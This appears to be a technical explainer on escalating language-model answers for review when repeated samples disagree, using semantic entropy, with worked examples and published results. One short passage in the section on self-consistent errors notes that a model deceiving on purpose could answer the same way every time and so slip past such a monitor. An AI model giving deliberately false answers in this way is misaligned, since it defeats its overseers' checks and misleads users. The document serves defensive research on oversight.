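# Escalating to stronger oversight when a language model's samples disagree

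## What a disagreement trigger is

A disagreement trigger is a rule for deciding when a language model's answer needs checking before anyone relies on it. The system asks the model the same question several times and compares the replies. If they differ by more than a set amount, the system escalates, which means it withholds the answer and either sends the case to another model or a human reviewer, or refuses to answer.

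The cancer drug sotorasib targets a mutant protein, KRAS G12C. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that, when asked for the drug's target, sometimes gave this answer and sometimes gave KRAS G12D, a different mutation, under identical instructions. Suppose a system samples the model ten times and gets G12C six times, G12D three times and an unrelated protein once. Each reply looks competent on its own, and the system has no answer key. It can send out the most common answer or treat the disagreement as a warning.

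### Why the answers vary

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities. The chosen token is added to the text the model uses to compute the next step, so one early difference can change the rest of the answer. A sample is one complete answer produced this way.

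The temperature setting controls how varied the draws are. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the model gives "C" a probability of 0.6, "D" 0.3 and everything else together 0.1, which we treat as a single token for simplicity. Temperature 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged. Temperature 0.5 sharpens them to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and temperature 2 flattens them to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. A disagreement trigger can't work at this setting. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) point out in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* that greedy decoding returns identical samples, so the measured disagreement is zero however uncertain the model is.

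### The four steps

1. Sample. The system draws several complete answers to the same prompt, typically somewhere between five and fifteen.
2. Compare. It sorts the answers into groups that share a meaning and reduces the grouping to one number. The simplest such number is the share of samples outside the largest group, which is 0.4 in the sotorasib case. Much of the research uses semantic entropy instead, a measure that is zero when all samples mean the same thing and grows as they spread over more groups.
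3. Apply a threshold. It checks the number against a limit that the designers chose beforehand, usually with the help of a calibration set, meaning cases whose correct answers they already had.
4. Act. Below the limit, the system sends out an answer, often the one from the largest group. Above it, the system escalates.

*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a complete system of this kind, which ran on a single consumer computer. A small model samples five answers to each question, and the software groups them (by exact match for multiple-choice questions) and computes the entropy over the groups. The threshold is the average entropy on the calibration questions that the small model answered correctly. If a question's entropy is above the threshold, the system sends it to a larger model. Otherwise, it returns the answer of the largest group.

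### Why scatter suggests error

Checking whether an answer sounds unsure is a poor alternative to comparing samples. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 142 factual questions, each asked once in full and once with a key detail removed. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". The models hedged more often when wrong than when right (24.7% against 11.1%), but far too rarely for a reader to tell wrong answers from right ones by tone.

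Asking a model the same question again gives information that the wording of a single answer lacks. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew the date. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the real date is in autumn. Kalai and colleagues trace such guesses to two stages of training. In the first stage, the model learns the statistics of a large body of text, but birthdays follow no pattern that would let it work them out. By their analysis, if a fifth of the birthday facts in the training text appear there exactly once, we should expect the resulting model to get at least a fifth of birthday facts wrong. Later training doesn't eliminate the guessing because most benchmarks award a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a guess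 never scores worse than abstaining.

If nothing in the training text favours one wrong date over the hundreds of others, the model spreads its probability across many of them, and repeated samples give different dates. Samples agree when a fact is well documented, because the probability is then concentrated on one answer.

Problems that require reasoning have a similar asymmetry. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) offers the intuition that several valid lines of reasoning lead to the one right answer, while faulty ones tend to lead to different answers. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model has to find the distance between the stops. One sample subtracted both distances from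 60, and another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Both reached 25. The model's greedy answer ignored the final 15 miles and came to 40. On a set of grade-school word problems, Wang and colleagues found that the share of samples agreeing with the majority answer correlated strongly with accuracy. But a model can still make the same mistake in every sample.

### Errors that scatter, errors that repeat, and deception

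Farquhar and colleagues use the word confabulation only for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed (the number that starts off the random draws) can change them. The birthday guesses fit this definition, and so does another case from Kalai and colleagues, who asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and got only "2" or "3", when the correct answer is 1. A trigger can be useful even in a case like this, where no vote among the samples could have produced the right answer, because the disagreement was enough to show that something was wrong.

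A self-consistent error is a wrong answer that the model repeats in every sample. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) take the model's greedy answer, draw 15 more samples at temperature 0.5, and count an error as self-consistent only if all 16 answers mean the same thing. A common misconception in the training text could plausibly produce such an error. Because the samples all agree, the trigger doesn't escalate the wrong answer.

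Whether an error counts as self-consistent depends partly on how many samples are drawn. If a model repeats a wrong answer in 97% of its samples and gives a different answer in the other 3%, fifteen independent samples will all show the same error about 63% of the time (0.97 to the fifteenth power), and it will count as self-consistent. Drawing more samples would reveal disagreement for some errors, but it wouldn't help with an error to which the model gives practically all its probability.

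A disagreement trigger can miss deliberate deception, which doesn't come from a lack of knowledge. A model that gives a false answer in pursuit of some goal could give the same answer every time, and its samples would look just like those of a self-consistent error or a correct answer. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly exclude this case. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a plain-language account by their Oxford research group, OATML, says that low entropy gives moderate confidence that the model has not made a careless error, but does not rule out bad training or deception.

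### Earlier forms of the idea

Two older lines of work meet in the disagreement trigger, one about declining to answer and one about comparing several answers.

*Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits the penalty-based account of rejection to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 studied pattern-recognition systems that may reject an input instead of classifying it. If a wrong answer carries a penalty and a rejection carries a smaller one, the best policy is to reject whenever the expected penalty for answering exceeds the penalty for rejecting. For example, if the penalty for a rejection is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the system should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below 10%. Chow's rule requires that probability, which nobody has directly for a language model, so disagreement among samples serves as a stand-in.

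The practice of comparing outputs came from safety engineering. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from the same specification, and the system compares the programs' outputs as it runs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two systems that escalated when programs disagreed. On the Swedish railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red if two programs gave different results. On the Airbus A310, the slat and flap control disconnected when the outputs of two programs differed by more than a threshold for longer than a set delay.

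Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. They had 27 students each write a missile-warning program and ran every version on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed on the same case 1,255 times. If failures were independent, the versions' individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such cases, roughly a tenth as many. The students had worked separately but made mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem. There is much less reason to expect independent failures from a language model's samples, since the same model produces them all.

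Query by committee, which Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed in 1992, uses disagreement to limit human labeling. Several models trained on the same examples vote on each new one, and a person labels only those on which the models disagree. Wang and colleagues later applied voting to samples from a single language model, a method they called self-consistency. They sampled 40 reasoning paths per problem and took the most common final answer, which raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on grade-school math problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. They also noted that low agreement could indicate low confidence.

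Their method needed answers that software could match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) removed that restriction by grouping free-form answers according to meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer and "Rome" as another. Farquhar and colleagues developed the method further in 2024.

### Scoring a trigger

The ten invented cases below, each with ten samples, are enough to define the usual measures. The leading answer is the answer shared by the largest group of samples, and the rule escalates a case when more than two samples fall outside that group. Case H is the sotorasib question.

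| Case | Samples outside the largest group | Leading answer | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | correct | answer |
| B | 0 | correct | answer |
| C | 0 | wrong | answer |
| D | 1 | correct | answer |
| E | 1 | correct | answer |
| F | 2 | correct | answer |
| G | 3 | wrong | escalate |
| H | 4 | correct | escalate |
| I | 5 | wrong | escalate |
| J | 7 | wrong | escalate |

Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers without escalating, which here is six of ten, or 60%. Selective risk is the error rate among those answered cases. Here it is one of six, or about 17%, compared with 40% if the system had answered everything. Both measures are needed, because a system can achieve a low selective risk by answering almost nothing. The drawback in this example is that the trigger held back a correct answer in case H.

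AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) evaluates the signal without using a particular threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen error shows more disagreement than a randomly chosen correct answer, with ties counting half. For example, four errors and six correct answers make 24 pairs. If the error shows more disagreement in 17 pairs and ties in two, the AUROC is 18/24, or 0.75. A perfect signal scores 1, and a coin toss scores 0.5. In the experiment by Sadi and colleagues, hedging scored 0.56.

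Case C is a self-consistent error, and without it the AUROC would rise to 0.94. A stricter threshold would not help. If the system escalated at any disagreement, it would answer only A, B and C, and selective risk would rise to 33%.

### Where the case goes

Escalation by itself corrects nothing. It moves the case somewhere else, and whether that helps depends on the destination.

Escalating to another model helps only if that model is right on the cases the first one gets wrong, and a better average score doesn't guarantee this. In a small pilot by Pishehvar and colleagues, a small and a large model both failed on 72% of questions from PopQA, a set that includes many questions about obscure people and things. The small model's uncertainty was justified, but the large model lacked the same facts, so looking them up would have helped more than escalating. If the worry is deception, the case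 needs a trusted model, one that its overseers judge unlikely to mislead on purpose, even if it is less capable.

Confabulations are fluent and tend to sound plausible, so a human reviewer needs some other way to check the answer, such as a drug reference for the sotorasib question. The reviewer also needs time. A service that gets 10,000 questions a day and escalates as often as the rule in the table would send its reviewers 4,000 of them.

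A refusal, or abstention, helps when no answer is less harmful than a wrong one and the person or system receiving it has something to fall back on. A train can wait at a red signal, and the A310 had backup procedures for continuing and landing safely. If the question lacks a needed detail, the system can ask for it instead of refusing. Sadi and colleagues counted such requests as abstentions. When they shortened "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" to "Of which tribe was this chief?", asking back was the sensible reply. Across all the questions shortened in this way, the five models asked back or declined 33.7% of the time, and 52% of the answers they did give were wrong.

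## Drawing the samples and measuring disagreement

A disagreement score depends on both how uncertain the model is and how the designers measure disagreement. The same question can score near zero or near the maximum depending on the number of samples, the temperature and the test for whether two answers mean the same thing.

### How many samples

With too few samples, a trigger can miss disagreement by chance. If a model gives one particular answer 80% of the time, three independent samples will all agree on it 51% of the time, five will 33% of the time, and ten will 11% of the time.

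Farquhar and colleagues drew ten samples for sentence-length answers, and ten is a common choice in later research. Pishehvar and colleagues tested whether fewer would be enough. They gave a small model 250 grade-school math problems and measured how well entropy separated its wrong answers from its right ones. The AUROC was 0.791 with three samples, 0.865 with five and 0.862 with ten. The difference between five and ten is smaller than the variation from random sampling. When the team ran the same 96 arithmetic questions twice through the same models, the AUROC was 0.830 in one run and 0.867 in the other. Five samples were enough for this model on problems with a single numerical answer, but questions that allow many different answers may need more.

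### Temperature

At a low temperature, the model repeats its most likely answer and looks more certain than it is. In the sotorasib example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raised the probability of the token "C" from 0.6 to 0.78. If that token alone determines the answer, the chance that all five samples give "C" rises from 8% to 29%. *HACK* (2025) reports this effect in the Mistral family of models, where more wrong answers looked certain when measured by semantic entropy at temperature 0.5 than at 1.

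A high temperature can produce odd answers that reflect the random draw more than any gap in the model's knowledge. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that changing the temperature brought the model's confidence closer to its accuracy only when accuracy also fell. There is no agreed best setting. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, limiting each draw to the most likely tokens, and did not find their method very sensitive to such details. They also drew a separate answer at temperature 0.1 and used it to judge the model's accuracy, so the answer a system sends out need not be one of the samples it compares. Pishehvar and colleagues sampled at 0.7. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) compared four temperatures for a related signal, the way entropy changes over the steps of a chain of reasoning. At every setting, the signal identified a group of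 problems that the model answered more accurately. The accuracy gap showed no clear trend with temperature, measuring 23.1 percentage points at 0.3, 16.6 at 0.5, 21.9 at 0.7 and 14.4 at 1.0.

Raising the temperature doesn't guarantee more varied answers. The software applies the temperature to one token at a time, and *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) gives a two-token counter-example. The first token has two options that are almost equally likely. If the slightly likelier one is chosen, the second token is close to a coin toss; if the other is chosen, the second token is almost fixed. A higher temperature makes the less likely first token more common, so more answers have an almost fixed second token. In the paper's example, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 slightly lowers the entropy of the whole output, from about 1.08 to 1.05.

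Some models don't let the designer choose a temperature. OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models, lists temperature in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* among the settings that the model no longer supports and will ignore. It gives the same notice for Claude Opus 4.7. A designer therefore can't tune a trigger for these models by adjusting the temperature.

### Rewording the question

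If a model's answer depends on how the question happens to be worded, ten samples from the same wording can agree on an answer that a paraphrase would change. One remedy is to sample from paraphrases as well. *Inv-Entropy* (2025) uses ten versions of each question, the original and nine paraphrases written by ChatGPT. *Mapping from Meaning* found that one sample from a new paraphrase adds more information than another sample from a wording already used.

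The benefit of rewording questions is less clear for catching errors. In *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote three paraphrases of each question and drew eight samples from each at temperature 0.8. They discarded paraphrases that were nearly identical to the original or strayed too far from it, since a paraphrase that changes the question creates disagreement unrelated to the model's knowledge. They tested two models in three question-answering settings. Compared with ordinary semantic entropy, rewording alone raised the AUROC in three of the six combinations and lowered it in the other three. A more elaborate way of grouping the answers raised it in all six. Adding rewording to the better grouping raised the AUROC by about 0.05 for Qwen3-14B in two settings, and otherwise made little difference or lowered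 it slightly. On this evidence, improving the grouping is the better first step for a designer with limited time.

### Grouping answers by meaning

The standard test of whether two free-form answers share a meaning is two-way entailment. One answer entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers go into the same group only if each entails the other. With four answers to the sotorasib question, the procedure runs like this:

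1. "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C" comes first and starts a group.
2. "The target is the G12C mutant of KRAS" entails the first answer and follows from it, so it joins that group.
3. "It targets KRAS G12D" does neither, so it starts a second group.
4. "It targets a mutant form of KRAS" follows from the first answer but doesn't entail it, because some other mutation would also make it true. The same goes for the G12D answer. It starts a third group.

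The software compares each new answer only with the first member of each existing group. Each comparison takes up to two entailment checks, one in each direction. If ten samples share one meaning, grouping them takes nine comparisons and 18 checks. If all ten differ, it takes 45 comparisons and up to 90 checks.

A separate model usually does the checking. Farquhar and colleagues tried DeBERTa, a fairly small language model trained to recognize entailment, and GPT-3.5. They gave GPT-3.5 the question and both answers and told it to reply "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". They chose it for sentence-length answers because its judgments agreed well with those of human raters. The checker needs the question because "Paris" makes no claim by itself, but means the same as "The capital of France is Paris" when it answers "What is the capital of France?"

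Comparing each answer with only one member per group is safe only if A matches C whenever A matches B and B matches C. Entailment models are too noisy to guarantee this. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, point out that the groups can depend on the order of the samples as a result. Suppose the checker accepts A with B and B with C, but not A with C. If A comes first, C ends up in a group of its own. If B comes first, all three end up in one group and no disagreement is measured. Li and Du instead give each answer partial membership in several groups, based on its similarity to all the others. Tong and colleagues still assign each answer to one group, but they build the groups in stages. They merge identical answers, then answers whose numerical representations are very close, and use entailment only for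 the rest. Finally, they re-examine the borderline pairs.

No procedure can settle how fine the groups should be. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave 1 October 1998 and others just 1998. The grouping separated them, so the question scored as uncertain even though the answers didn't conflict. The exact day might matter to someone drawing up a contract, but not to most readers. For very short answers, the team used a looser rule that groups two answers if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other.

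### From groups to a number

The simplest measure is the majority share, the fraction of samples in the largest group. If k is the number of samples and n(C) is the number in group C, the majority share is the largest value of n(C)/k. The disagreement score in the table of ten cases above is one minus this share.

Semantic entropy takes all the groups into account. Its general form is

H = -Σ p(C) log p(C),

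where p(C) is the probability that an answer belongs to group C and the sum runs over the groups. The two main versions differ in how they estimate p(C).

The probability-weighted version uses the probabilities that the model assigned to its own tokens. Multiplying these together gives the probability of a whole answer, but the product shrinks with every extra token, so long answers would look improbable merely for being long. Farquhar and colleagues correct for length by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them, a step for which they say there is little theoretical justification. If q(s) is the length-corrected probability of sample s, then

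p(C) = (sum of q(s) over the samples in C) / (sum of q(s) over all samples).

Suppose two samples with q of 0.8 and 0.7 share a meaning and a third, with q of 0.5, has a different meaning. The first group's q values add up to 1.5, which can't be a probability. Dividing each group's sum by the total of 2.0 gives the two groups probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, and the entropy is 0.56.

The discrete version ignores token probabilities and counts the answers in each group, so p(C) = n(C)/k. In the same example, the groups get probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, and the entropy is 0.64. Farquhar and colleagues introduced this version because GPT-4's token probabilities were unavailable when they ran their experiments, and they found that it performed about as well. It needs only the text of the answers, so it works with any model.

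For the sotorasib case, with ten samples grouped 6, 3 and 1, the discrete calculation is

H = -(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90.

The score is in nats because it uses natural logarithms. The maximum for ten samples is log 10, or 2.30 nats, when every answer differs. Pishehvar and colleagues divide the score by this maximum to get a number between 0 and 1, which is 0.39 in this example. The table shows the same calculation for other splits of ten samples.

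| Split of ten samples | Share outside the largest group | Entropy (nats) | Entropy / log 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 6, 4 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 5, 5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.4 | 1.23 | 0.53 |
| All different | 0.9 | 2.30 | 1 |

By majority share, the 5–5 split is more uncertain than 6–3–1. By entropy it is less uncertain, 0.69 nats against 0.90, because the answers fall into only two groups. A trigger with a limit of 0.8 nats would therefore escalate the sotorasib question but not the 5–5 split. That seems the wrong way round if the system is meant to send out the leading answer, since a tie has no leading answer. But majority share is the same for 6–4 and 6–1–1–1–1, even though the second split has nearly twice the entropy and its scattered minority looks more like the guesses about Adam Kalai's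 birthday.

Scores from different systems are hard to compare. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* uses base-2 logarithms, which give bits instead of nats, so the 6–3–1 split would score 1.30 there. Dividing by log k removes the difference in units. Pishehvar and colleagues do this to make scores from different numbers of samples comparable, but it only partly works, since an 80–20 split scores 0.31 with five samples and 0.22 with ten.

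### Meanings that the samples miss

The discrete formula assigns zero probability to any meaning that doesn't appear in the samples. If the model could give twenty different answers, ten samples can show at most half of them, so the entropy comes out too low. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) used probability-weighted entropy from 100 samples as a stand-in for the true value and found that the discrete estimate from ten samples was too low on average. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025), average entropy over 175 programming problems given to GPT-4o rose from 1.22 with five samples to 2.23 with thirty, and only then began to level off.

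Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a limited catch, and McCabe and colleagues borrow from their solution. The key quantity is the number of groups with exactly one member. The 6–3–1 split has one such group among ten samples, which suggests that an eleventh sample would have about a one-in-ten chance of showing a new meaning. An older correction, by Chao and Shen, shrinks the observed shares to 90% of their size, giving 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09. It then divides each term of the entropy, -p log p, by 1 - (1 - p)^10, the chance that a group with share p would appear in ten samples. This raises the estimate from 0.90 to 1.06 nats.

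The correction breaks down when all ten samples differ, because the formula then assigns zero total probability to the observed meanings. McCabe and colleagues' own version handles that case by measuring how similar the answers are. On biomedical questions, it cut the mean squared error of the ten-sample estimate from 1.6–2.0 to 0.7–0.8, depending on the model. A later estimator in *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) solves an equation for the missing share instead of estimating it directly from the single-member groups. In simulations with ten draws, it had the lowest average error whenever there were more possible categories than draws.

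However, a trigger can work without the true entropy if its scores rank risky questions above safe ones and its threshold is set under the same conditions the system will run in. If every score is too low by a similar amount, a threshold chosen with the same number of samples compensates for the error. But a threshold chosen with thirty samples may be wrong for a system that runs with five.

### Long answers and code

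Two-way entailment fails on long answers because two consistent biographies may not entail each other if, for example, one covers the person's family and the other their career. Farquhar and colleagues therefore score each claim separately. A language model first breaks the text into factual claims, then writes six questions that each claim could answer. The original model answers each question three times without seeing the claim, and the software computes the entropy of those three answers plus the claim. The claim's score is the average entropy over its six questions.

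The researchers tested the procedure on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but no extensive coverage online. The biographies contained 150 claims, 45 of them false. The procedure takes 18 new answers per claim, or 2,700 in total. Most of its errors came from the question-writing step, because the questions sometimes missed the point of a claim. GPT-4 also often declined to answer, and matching refusals would count as agreement. The researchers therefore assigned the maximum entropy to any question where more than half of the answers contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available".

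Code has an advantage over prose because software can test what it does. Two programs may look nothing alike and still do the same job, so the natural comparison is to run them on the same inputs and group those whose outputs match. This can miss differences if the inputs are poorly chosen. For example, two median functions could agree on every list with an odd number of entries while one of them mishandles lists with an even number. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) uses symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols that stand for many possible inputs at once and follows the paths the program can take. It then computes entropy over the resulting groups, as for prose.

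### Cheaper estimates

Drawing ten samples for every question multiplies the compute needed to answer, even though most questions may be easy. Stopping early can reduce it. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses the samples drawn so far to estimate the entropy, along with a variance that indicates how far off the estimate might be. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection*, keep sampling until the variance falls below a set limit, so questions with a clear result get fewer samples than doubtful ones. When few samples were allowed, their method performed as well as existing ones with about half as many samples.

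A semantic entropy probe removes the need for repeated sampling once the system is running. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, train a simple classifier on a model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. For each training question, they take the greedy answer and record the hidden state at one token and one layer of the network. They then draw ten samples at temperature 1, compute the semantic entropy and label the question high or low. The classifier learns to predict this label from the hidden state. Training doesn't require correct answers, because the labels are computed from the model's own samples.

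The probe can read the model's state near the end of a single answer or at the last token of the question. Reading it at the last token of the question would let a system escalate without generating an answer. Near the end of the answer, the probes separated high-entropy from low-entropy questions with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. Some of the highest values came from a biomedical set with many yes-or-no questions. Answers to these questions have few possible meanings, so a probe can do well just by recognizing that kind of question.

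A further experiment gives better evidence that the probes track uncertainty. Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B trivia questions with and without a passage containing the answer. The passage raised accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered the average entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell too, though its training had included no questions with passages. But the probes predicted errors less well than full sampling, and they need access to hidden states, which commercial providers don't always give.

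Probes can also fail on unfamiliar material. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes to predict whether answers were correct. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking, one of the more robust designs scored 0.63 on short answers when trained on the same dataset, but 0.32 when trained on a single dataset from a different task. Their comparison did not include semantic entropy probes, which performed better on new tasks than correctness probes did in Kossen and colleagues' tests. But Stacey and colleagues also found that probes that combine information from the whole answer transfer better than those that read a single token, as Kossen and colleagues' probes do.

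### Faults in the measurement

Pishehvar and colleagues logged what went wrong while they built their system. Three of the faults crashed the program, so they were easy to notice, but the others produced plausible numbers.

When the team asked a model for the capital of Australia, several samples correctly named Canberra and then added invented details, such as a false history or made-up statistics. The short answers didn't entail the longer ones, so the software put them in different groups. The normalized entropy was therefore close to its maximum of 1, even though almost all the samples agreed on the capital. The team fixed this by extracting the short final answer from each sample and grouping only those. But the invented details were also confabulations, and a trigger based only on the short answers will miss them. The system should therefore either return only the short answer or check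 each claim in the full text before people read it.

A second fault came from the entailment checker, a version of DeBERTa. The team had wrapped each answer in a template that repeated the question, because short answers need context. The checker had not been trained on text in that form and gave low entailment scores even to answers with nearly identical wording, which raised entropy throughout. Farquhar and colleagues also joined the question to each answer when they used DeBERTa, so the practice can work, but it has to suit the checker. An easy way to test the grouping is to feed the system several copies of the same answer and check that the entropy is zero.

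The last fault was in the grading. For questions about obscure people, the software kept only the last sentence of each response and searched it for the correct answer. One response correctly described George Rankin as a politician, then gave his years in the Australian parliament in a second sentence. The software discarded the first sentence and marked the response wrong. Grading the full text raised the larger model's accuracy from 12% to 28% and the smaller one's from 4% to 12%. The fault had gone unnoticed because it only made both models seem weak. A fault like this can invalidate any test of the disagreement scores without changing the scores themselves, because many of the responses marked wrong are correct.

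## Testing whether disagreement predicts error

To test a disagreement signal, a designer needs questions with known answers. The system answers each question and computes a disagreement score, and a grader marks the answer right or wrong. The signal is useful on that task if wrong answers tend to have higher scores than right ones. Published results vary so much between tasks and models that a signal's success on someone else's questions is weak evidence that it will work on one's own.

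### The 2024 Nature study

In June 2024, Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature* the test that made semantic entropy widely known. They gave six open-weight models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, 400 test questions from each of five datasets: TriviaQA (trivia), SQuAD (general knowledge from Wikipedia), BioASQ (life sciences), NQ-Open (real Google searches) and SVAMP (elementary arithmetic word problems). They left out the background passages supplied with some questions because the models made too few errors to study when they had them. GPT-4 graded each answer against a reference answer, and the team checked its grading against human judgment.

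Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across the 30 combinations of model and dataset. On the same average, entropy computed without grouping the answers by meaning scored 0.691. Showing the model its own samples and asking whether its main answer was true scored 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's hidden states scored 0.687. The average for semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

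The team also measured rejection accuracy, which is one minus the selective risk. Semantic entropy beat the other methods on this measure too, averaged over every possible cut-off. In the test on GPT-4's biographies, semantic entropy gave the highest accuracy until the system had rejected 20% of the claims. Beyond that point, asking the model whether each claim was true gave slightly higher accuracy.

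The trained classifier could in principle learn to recognize errors that a model repeats every time, yet it did worse than semantic entropy. From this, Farquhar and colleagues inferred that confabulations were a principal category of error, but that may not hold for other tasks. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) measured how often the samples for a wrong answer all fell into one group, which gives zero entropy. This happened for 39% of wrong answers on a set of ambiguous questions and 99% on financial summaries, the lowest and highest shares it found.

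*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) later reran the method on the same five datasets and found that its performance varied between them. With the 7-billion-parameter Falcon model, the mean AUROC over the five was 0.74, but the AUROC was 0.831 on BioASQ and only 0.665 on SQuAD. Accuracy averaged over all cut-offs was 50% on BioASQ and 25% on SQuAD. Rejecting uncertain answers can't raise accuracy much when the model gets most of the questions wrong.

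Semantic entropy had its lowest score, 0.595, in *BEACON* (2026), which used a different benchmark. That paper proposes a rival method that uses semantic entropy as one of 31 inputs, so its developers had little reason to tune the semantic entropy baseline. The evidence on other languages is more encouraging. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) tested semantic entropy and two other detectors in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The models' accuracy fell sharply in the languages with less training text, but the drop in the detectors' performance was often several times smaller.

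### What the signal has to predict

A system that escalates to a larger model could use disagreement to predict that the small model is wrong, that the larger model would correct the error, or that the larger model is right. Pishehvar and colleagues tested all three predictions on 250 grade-school math problems from GSM8K. They used the 1-billion and 12-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3 and measured disagreement as semantic entropy over ten samples from the smaller model. Because high entropy should indicate error, they tested the third prediction by scoring whether high entropy predicted that the larger model was wrong, which is equivalent to testing whether low entropy predicted that it was right.

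| Outcome to predict | AUROC of semantic entropy (95% interval) | AUROC of question difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Small model is wrong | 0.871 (0.820–0.915) | 0.649 |
| Larger model would correct the error | 0.734 (0.668–0.799) | 0.522 |
| Larger model is wrong | 0.639 (0.570–0.709) | 0.633 |

The scores are lower for outcomes that depend more on the larger model, because the signal uses only the small model's samples. Those samples help predict the larger model's performance only to the extent that the same questions are hard for both models.

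In the counts behind the table, the small model got 93 of the 250 problems right and 157 wrong. The larger model got 50 of those 157 right and failed on the other 107. A perfect detector of the small model's errors would therefore escalate about two problems the larger model can't fix for every one it can. If the detector gave all 157 errors the same score, its AUROC for predicting a correction would be only 0.73, because it couldn't separate the 50 fixable errors from the other 107. By comparison, 0.734 looks like a good result for a signal that uses no information from the larger model.

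The outcome to test depends on what the system does when samples disagree. If it sends the case to a human reviewer or refuses to answer, it is enough to know that the small model is probably wrong. If it sends the case to a larger model, the designer needs to know whether escalation would fix the answer. A reported AUROC is hard to compare with those in other papers unless the paper specifies which of these outcomes it measured.

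The main result held on a second sample of 150 different GSM8K problems, where entropy scored 0.863 for predicting the small model's errors. Its score for predicting corrections fell to 0.648, with an interval from 0.549 to 0.743. I would treat entropy's ability to detect errors on GSM8K as established for this pair of models, and its ability to predict corrections as likely but imprecisely measured.

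### The difficulty control

Entropy predicted the small model's errors almost as well in the two runs of synthetic arithmetic questions mentioned earlier, scoring 0.830 and 0.867. Pishehvar and colleagues at first accepted this as a success, but then tried a rule that multiplies the number of digits in a question by its number of operations. A short text-matching script can extract both numbers from the question without calling any model. The rule scored 0.839 and 0.830, which is a tie given how much entropy's score varied between the runs.

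A signal can rank errors well merely by tracking how hard the questions look. The designer then spends compute on ten samples and the grouping step to get information already available from the question. AUROC doesn't reveal this problem. The values of 0.83 on the arithmetic questions and 0.87 on GSM8K look equally convincing, and only the comparison with difficulty distinguishes the two results.

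On GSM8K, entropy predicted error better than difficulty did, by 0.222. The team deliberately favored difficulty in this comparison by measuring it as the number of calculation lines in the reference solution, which no working system would have. Entropy could therefore distinguish between problems that need the same number of steps, which is what a designer would want it to do.

Difficulty is harder to control for when the outcome is whether the larger model would correct the error. The small model already gets easy questions right, and both models fail on the hardest ones, so escalation helps most on questions of medium difficulty. Ranking questions from easy to hard puts those that neither model can answer at the top, which helps explain the score of 0.522 in the table. Pishehvar and colleagues therefore added a second version of the control, which scores each question by how often escalation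 helped on other questions of similar difficulty. This version scored 0.499 on GSM8K, so entropy still scored higher. They recommend computing both versions and requiring the signal to beat the better one.

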